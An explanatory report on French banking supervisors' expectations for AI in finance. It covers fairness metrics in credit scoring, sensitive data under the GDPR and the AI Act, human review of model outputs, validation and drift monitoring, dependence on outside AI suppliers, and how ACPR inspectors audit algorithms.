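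EU consumer credit rules and the AI Act also have different aims. The credit rules require lenders to assess creditworthiness mainly to protect people from debts they cannot repay, while the AI Act is more concerned with creditworthy people who are denied credit. Sufficiency suits the first aim, and separation suits the second. On fairness, this difference can change which model a lender should choose, even though Beau has called the requirements of the AI Act and the sectoral rules very similar.

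### What ACPR staff ask of firms

Chhun and colleagues ask each firm to decide which biases it wants to prevent or correct, by what standard, and how it will weigh fairness against other goals. The firm's leadership should set the direction rather than leave it to data scientists alone. Beyond the legal minimum, a firm can either aim to avoid adding to the bias already in the data or try to reduce existing inequalities.

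The choice of measure depends on the use. Independence suits groups with similar levels of risk. Where risk differs, Chhun and colleagues lean towards sufficiency if the difference reflects factors the firm may legitimately consider, and towards separation if it mainly reflects past discrimination or structural inequality. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle the hardest cases. For example, an insecure job makes a borrower riskier, but may itself result from inequality.

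Firms in the workshops almost always compared groups by one trait at a time. Chhun and colleagues treat that as a minimum and encourage firms to combine traits, since a model can treat men and women equally overall and still treat women under 25 badly. Firms usually hold only a few sensitive variables, so combining two or three is manageable as long as the groups are not too small.

Small groups make every result less certain. Chhun and colleagues therefore want three things reported as standard:

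- a confidence interval for each fairness measure;
- for models trained in-house, how much the measure changes when the firm trains the model again;
- where a test finds no significant gap, the smallest gap it could have detected.

With only 100 applicants per group, the 21-point approval gap in the example has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8 to 34 points. Testing many groups raises the risk of false positives. A firm that tests 20 subgroups of a fair model at the usual 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one statistically significant gap.

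The paper offers no universal threshold for an unacceptable gap. The best-known candidate is the American four-fifths rule, under which a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The separation example fails this test, because 55 is 72% of 76. But a lender that approves 95% of one group and 80% of another passes, even though it refuses the second group four times as often. Chhun and colleagues are right to reject a mechanical cut-off. Still, firms had asked for clearer rules and received a method for making and defending their own choices. Supervisors may also find it hard to treat two firms consistently when each has set its own limit.

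A firm that finds a bias can correct the data before training, add a fairness constraint during training, or adjust the results afterwards. If it has bought a closed model, it can usually only adjust the results. Any correction may make the model less accurate or harder to explain, and a model that becomes fairer by gender may become less fair by age. Researchers disagree about whether making a model fairer always makes it less accurate. Chhun and colleagues suggest that firms show they have looked for ways to improve both fairness and accuracy, and that they record the trade-offs they accept.

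These methods suit models that predict a single outcome, such as default. They do not transfer directly to a language model that writes to customers, because many answers may be acceptable and customers seldom say which group they belong to. For such systems, Chhun and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal representations, its answers to varied prompts and any decisions based on its output. The three group measures still apply to those decisions.

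### Testing for bias without the data

A lender can count defaults among the borrowers it approved, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate that, and the methods for doing so have a mixed record. Separation, and the half of sufficiency that concerns refused applicants, therefore depend partly on uncertain estimates.

Lenders often do not know which groups their customers belong to. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other traits, with limited exceptions such as explicit consent. Discrimination law also covers age and gender, but the GDPR treats them as ordinary personal data. Most firms hold both, along with customers' place of residence, and some insurers hold health data. A typical French lender can therefore test its model for fairness to women but not to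 ethnic minorities. Yet the AI Act's preamble mentions discrimination by racial or ethnic origin when explaining why credit scoring is high-risk.

The Act originally made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process some sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extended this exception to firms that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, subject to "strict necessity". The firm must have no other way to achieve the aim. It must also keep the data secure, limit access, justify and document the use, and delete the data when it no longer needs them. It may not use them for other purposes or share them with third parties.

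At the July meeting, Félicien Vallet, head of the AI department at the CNIL, the French data protection authority, presented the extension as a permission only. It does not extend the duty to look for bias to every AI system. To get the missing data, a lender would still have to ask applicants about their origins. Such questions meet strong resistance in France, and the applicants who answered might not be typical.

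The ACPR's *Discussion paper “Algorithmic Fairness in the Financial Sector” Consultation questionnaire* asks firms whether they need to collect more sensitive data. Its 24 questions also cover how firms identify proxies, how they would justify a threshold, and whether some uses require a compromise between several measures. Beau drew attention to the consultation in his September 2026 speech, three weeks before it closed on the 30th. The ACPR promised a summary by the end of the year. In early December, neither the summary nor any individual responses appeared to be public.

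## Human oversight, model validation and accountability

A lender that has tested its scoring model for bias will still make some wrong decisions, and firms usually rely on a person to catch them. In 2020, Dupont and colleagues considered it essential that staff who check an algorithm's results remain independent of it. Experts can spot obvious errors, and their corrections help keep the algorithm accurate and stable.

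But employees who review an algorithm's results may approve all of them, errors included. They can blame the machine for an error they approved, whereas wrongly overruling it would be their own mistake. None of the ACPR's workshops measured how often this happened.

Dupont and colleagues propose four precautions:

- The firm decides in advance when staff may intervene, and writes the rules for review into its internal control procedures.
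- Reviewers get enough of an explanation to see why a result may be wrong and to replace it with a better one.
- The people who use the results neither designed the algorithm nor belong to the team that monitors it.
- Staff do not write or reword the algorithm's explanations.

An employee who rewrites the reasons for a refusal to make them sound better can hide a fault in the model, because the stated reasons no longer match the factors that produced the score. Loan officers can still record why they overruled a score, since that explains their own decision rather than the score.

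Written rules do little to remove the fear of blame, though. An analyst who expects trouble for overruling the system will defer to it unless managers make clear that a reasoned override is not a fault. To detect this problem, Hub France IA's *Risk Control of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), a white paper by specialists from BNP Paribas, La Banque Postale and Société Générale, proposes monitoring how often staff override the model, and why. A rate near zero could mean that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking it. A firm could find out which by including a few cases in which it knows the model's output is wrong.

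Banks disagree about how much analysts should see. In slides from a June 2026 conference on AML-CFT, published by the ACPR (2026), the online bank BoursoBank says it does not tell analysts which variables triggered an alert, to avoid biasing them. Nickel, which offers basic payment accounts, wants to be able to explain its algorithms' results to analysts, auditors and regulators. BoursoBank's practice protects analysts' independence but makes it harder to notice when a model keeps reacting to something irrelevant. A bank could get both benefits by revealing the reasons only after the analyst has recorded a first opinion. The slides give no error rates for either approach.

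Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains in that class under the AI Act even if it has a human reviewer. The Act requires human oversight of all such systems. Article 14 requires providers to design them so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the output, reverse a result and stop the system.

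### One model from design to use

Banks screen payments against sanctions lists, and the screening software also flags innocent people with similar names. In the main AML-CFT workshop that Dupont and colleagues describe, front-line analysts reviewed every alert and passed those they could not resolve to compliance analysts. The compliance analysts could release the payment, reject it or refer a possible namesake to the authority in charge of asset freezes. The bank was adding a neural network that compared how names sound, analysed addresses and free text, and sent the most sensitive alerts straight to compliance.

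Accuracy alone is a poor measure of such a model. If one alert in 1,000 concerns someone who is on a list, a model that dismissed every alert would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every real match. Data scientists therefore use measures such as the F1 score, which combines the share of real matches that the model catches with the share of the alerts it flags that are real matches.

Firms also need business measures. The bank's front-line workload fell by about 10%, while the compliance team's rose slightly. Dupont and colleagues warn that a business measure must fit the firm's legal duties. For example, an insurer that judged a sales algorithm by revenue could bring back the conflicts of interest that the law is meant to prevent.

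A model that does well in tests may not keep doing well. The paper identifies three sources of instability:

- Drift: the data change until the model loses accuracy or other properties, such as freedom from bias. Monitoring should start with the incoming data, where the cause usually lies.
- Weak generalisation: the model does worse on real cases than on test data, because the two almost always differ.
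- Retraining: a new version may give a different answer on the same case. The firm can retrain less often, and should archive every version so that it can reproduce an old decision if a customer challenges it.

Good design prevents some of this. A model that uses "country" as a variable goes out of date when a government sanctions a new country. If the variable is "country on a given sanctions list", the firm only has to update the list.

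In 2020, firms with AI in production seldom took any of the three sources into account. Beau also warned in February 2025 that models that adjust their parameters in real time can drift quickly. That October, supervisors called for permanent monitoring of AML-CFT models, with retraining when they drift, in the ACPR's slides for a fintech forum, *Lutte contre le blanchiment et le financement du terrorisme (LCB-FT)* (2025). They also insisted that business staff take part in governing the models.

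The bank in the credit-scoring workshop tracked drift with the Population Stability Index. An analyst divides applicants into bands, multiplies the change in each band's share of the total by the natural logarithm of its new share over its old share, and adds up the results. If there are two bands and the lower one grows from 50% to 60% of applicants, the index is 0.1 × ln(1.2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8), or about 0.04. By a common rule of thumb, analysts start to worry at 0.1.

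In a recession, the same kinds of people may apply for loans but default more often, which the index would not detect. The bank therefore also tracked acceptance rates and recent defaults. Defaults give a late warning because they take months to appear.

### Who checks the model

Financial firms usually have three layers of internal control, which Hub France IA calls the three lines of defence. Business units check their own work, managers or dedicated control teams check the business units, and internal auditors periodically check the whole arrangement. Hub France IA adds that a model does not always need a second-line review before it goes live. This seems acceptable for a tool that sorts emails, but not for one that decides on loans.

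The credit-scoring workshop involved much stricter initial validation. The designers sent their documentation and all their source code to a separate validation team, which retrained and retested the model to see whether it got the same results. Dupont and colleagues write in their main text that the banking group's Risk Committee had to approve every deployment, even a patch. Their detailed account of the workshop limits this requirement to models also used in capital calculations. Some of these models then went to the European Central Bank. They recommend involving senior committees in a similar way for other uses, depending on how critical the use is.

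The bank planned to formally validate the sanctions model every year and after any significant change, with separate teams updating and validating it. Dupont and colleagues thought that machine learning needs shorter cycles, which make initial and continuing validation harder to tell apart. They also thought it sensible not to delay the deployment of this still experimental project with a heavy validation process. That is reasonable only if close monitoring starts on the first day.

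The bank also had to find out what the new process missed. Nobody looks at a transaction that raises no alert, so a firm that hands part of the screening to an algorithm gradually loses the ability to count the cases it misses. The bank therefore had some front-line analysts keep labelling cases by hand alongside the model. Their labels showed whether the model was still working and provided new training data.

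A second bank decided against this because its AI team judged that any sample with enough missed cases would be too large to review. Its model looked for suspicious transactions among all payments. If one unflagged transaction in 10,000 is suspicious, analysts must review 300,000 to expect to find 30. The first bank probably had an easier task because its model sorted alerts that other software had already raised.

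The second bank reported that the share of alerts leading to a report to the authorities had doubled. This measures the quality of the alerts, not how much suspicious activity the bank missed. The team had considered sending analysts a fixed number of the most suspicious cases below the alert threshold, but rejected the idea because of the extra work. Even a small monthly sample of these cases would have given the bank some evidence of what it was missing.

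Models also break down. A firm that has kept its old process can return to it during repairs, but one that has rebuilt the process around AI needs a purpose-built fallback, which is harder to set up and also needs validation. At the bank with the sanctions model, front-line teams had to remain able to handle every alert without a loss of quality. If the bank had cut those teams by the 10% of work that the model saved, it would have had no spare capacity when the model failed.

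Firms must report material changes in their internal models to the supervisor. Dupont and colleagues concluded that firms can treat machine learning models like traditional ones for this purpose, since both are recalibrated to new data. The firm must define in advance how it will judge whether a change is material.

### What the management body answers for

ACPR staff ask little of the management body specifically, that is, the board and senior executives who are legally answerable for how a firm is run. In the 2020 paper, Dupont and colleagues expect it to approve internal models and to receive a justification of how those models behave. They ask the firm as a whole to assign responsibilities in writing and to include AI in its risk map and continuity plans. In its July 2026 slides, the ACPR adds that fairness involves the institution's strategy, risk management and responsibility, so it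 is not a matter for data scientists alone. Neither document requires a director with AI expertise or makes directors personally liable for a model's mistakes.

General banking and insurance law also applies to AI. The EU's capital requirements directive makes a bank's management body accountable for its governance arrangements, and Solvency II gives an insurer's board ultimate responsibility for compliance. DORA makes the management body ultimately responsible for IT risk and requires its members to keep their knowledge of that risk up to date. Directors who approve an AI system for lending are accountable for it, as they are for the firm's other controls.

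The management body can oversee a model only if it knows the model's flaws. Hub France IA wants the risk management function to keep the management body informed of the assumptions behind models, their risks and any shortcomings.

Beau is more demanding in tone. In his November 2025 article, he wrote that institutions "cannot simply 'tick boxes'" and must have competent people who understand the algorithms in depth to manage and monitor them. When he first used the phrase, in December 2024, he applied it to the supervisor. He is stating his own expectations, and he does not define competence. The 2020 paper is more concrete and calls for in-house expertise ranging from data engineering to knowledge of the particular business. The second bank in the AML-CFT workshops built its team around people who knew both machine learning and the business.

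### Models from outside suppliers

Beau's standard is hard to meet when a firm buys its model. Dupont and colleagues want firms to analyse the risks before they outsource, especially reversibility, the ability to bring the work back in-house or move it elsewhere. They also say the supplier should document what it delivers, and that both the firm and the supervisor, for its inspections, should have technical, practical and legal access to the source code and the models.

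The consulting firm that helped lenders improve their regressions came close to this. Its clients could review each step in building a model and return to the plain regression at any time. They still depended on the firm's technical knowledge and remained responsible for validating the result. Dupont and colleagues advise caution about suppliers that hand over a finished model without the means to rebuild it.

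A bank that rents a leading language model over the internet usually receives neither the code nor the model, so it cannot meet the 2020 standard, though that standard is not binding. A bank can run an open-weight model on its own servers, which solves part of the problem, but it may still not know what data the model was trained on.

Dependence on a few suppliers also threatens the financial system. In Lisbon, Beau pointed out that the major providers of AI models are also key cloud computing providers. In *Cybersécurité*, a second speech to the securities lawyers on 9 September, Beau (2026) described how firms that outsource work can lose the ability to do it themselves, and then the ability to judge its quality. Suppliers can raise prices once a customer is locked in. He recalled that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled 8.5 million computers in July 2024.

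Beau advised firms to list their critical dependencies across all their IT, then prepare ways out of them, such as using several cloud providers, keeping critical data on their own servers, making data and applications portable, or using open-source software. He also cited a group of large German financial firms that audit the main cloud providers together. Joint audits seem especially useful for AI, because a single bank has little power to make a large supplier submit to an audit.

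Beau acknowledged that firms cannot easily avoid the largest suppliers. He named Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an example of systems that are becoming indispensable for cybersecurity because they find and fix weaknesses in software. A bank often has to give such a model very wide access to its systems to get the full benefit. This access creates new openings for attackers and may pass valuable information to a supplier outside Europe.

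No bank can control how a supplier releases such a model. That would require the staged release and independent evaluation that Beau called for in his other speech that day. He suggested that the first trusted partners might come from the G7, for example, and particularly wanted Europe to be able to evaluate models itself. Early access would give defenders time to repair their systems, but a small insurer outside the trusted group would have to wait for others to pass on the fixes.

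### How an inspector examines an algorithm

Dupont and colleagues distinguish between analytical audits, in which the auditor studies the documentation, source code, model and data, and empirical audits, in which the auditor treats the model as a black box and studies how it behaves. Auditors should use analytical methods for high-stakes algorithms. For other algorithms, they should first check that the firm was right to settle for a shallow explanation, and can then use empirical methods.

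Besides applying explanation methods, an auditor can run the model on a benchmark dataset of test cases that the auditor has prepared. The auditor can also build a challenger model for the same task and compare the results. Disagreements between the two models identify cases to investigate, though they do not show which model is wrong.

According to the paper, a supervisor probably could not easily find the resources for test cases or challenger models. A bank's credit model typically takes dozens of people several years to build, and the ACPR's inspections examine the existing model rather than build another. Each firm also stores its data differently, so the supervisor would have to adapt its test cases and challengers every time. Outputs differ too, as some transaction-monitoring models give a numerical score and others only a low, medium or high rating.

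In Lisbon, Beau proposed that the ACPR inspect only a few systems, but thoroughly. It would select them by risk and, where necessary, carry out "under-the-hood" inspections of their technical characteristics. The 2021 Tech Sprint supports this approach, since the teams had no access to the models or the data and missed the planted bias. The plan's weakness is that the ACPR must know which systems are risky before it examines them, so it needs good information from firms about the systems they run.

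The ACPR already has an AI tool for inspections called LUCIA. According to the ACPR, inspectors ask a bank for its data several weeks before they arrive, then check that the data are complete and sound. LUCIA uses a neural network to arrange customers on a map by risk profile, searches transactions for weak signs of money laundering, and draws networks of linked customers and counterparties. Inspectors use the results to choose which files to investigate. Beau writes that the tool lets them assess how well a bank's own AML-CFT models perform, which makes it something like a challenger model that the ACPR can reuse across banks.

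Hearst reported in *Crédit Agricole hit with €1.5M fine by French ACPR* that inspectors had used LUCIA at CRCAM Languedoc, a regional bank of the Crédit Agricole group, and that its use contributed to a penalty. The ACPR found that the bank monitored transactions with an incomplete set of scenarios. The inspectors used AI to find these gaps and were not inspecting the bank's own AI.

LUCIA can show what a bank's monitoring fails to catch, whatever technology the bank uses, but not how the bank built a model, who approved it or whether anyone checks it for drift. This distinction helps explain how the ACPR could say in July 2026 that it did not yet use its powers over AI in practice.

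The ACPR was still working out how to collect information, rate risks and choose systems to inspect. Its audit method will focus on performance and robustness, explainability, fairness, and cybersecurity and privacy, with technical help from state bodies and research institutes. Firms will need the staff and tools to prove that they comply. Hub France IA warned in 2022 that compliance costs could rise drastically for companies that were slow to design a full control process, and that banks' own checks for AI risks remained largely non-industrialised. For now, a firm's own validators and auditors are probably the only people who will examine how its AI systems work, except for the internal models that supervisors already approve.
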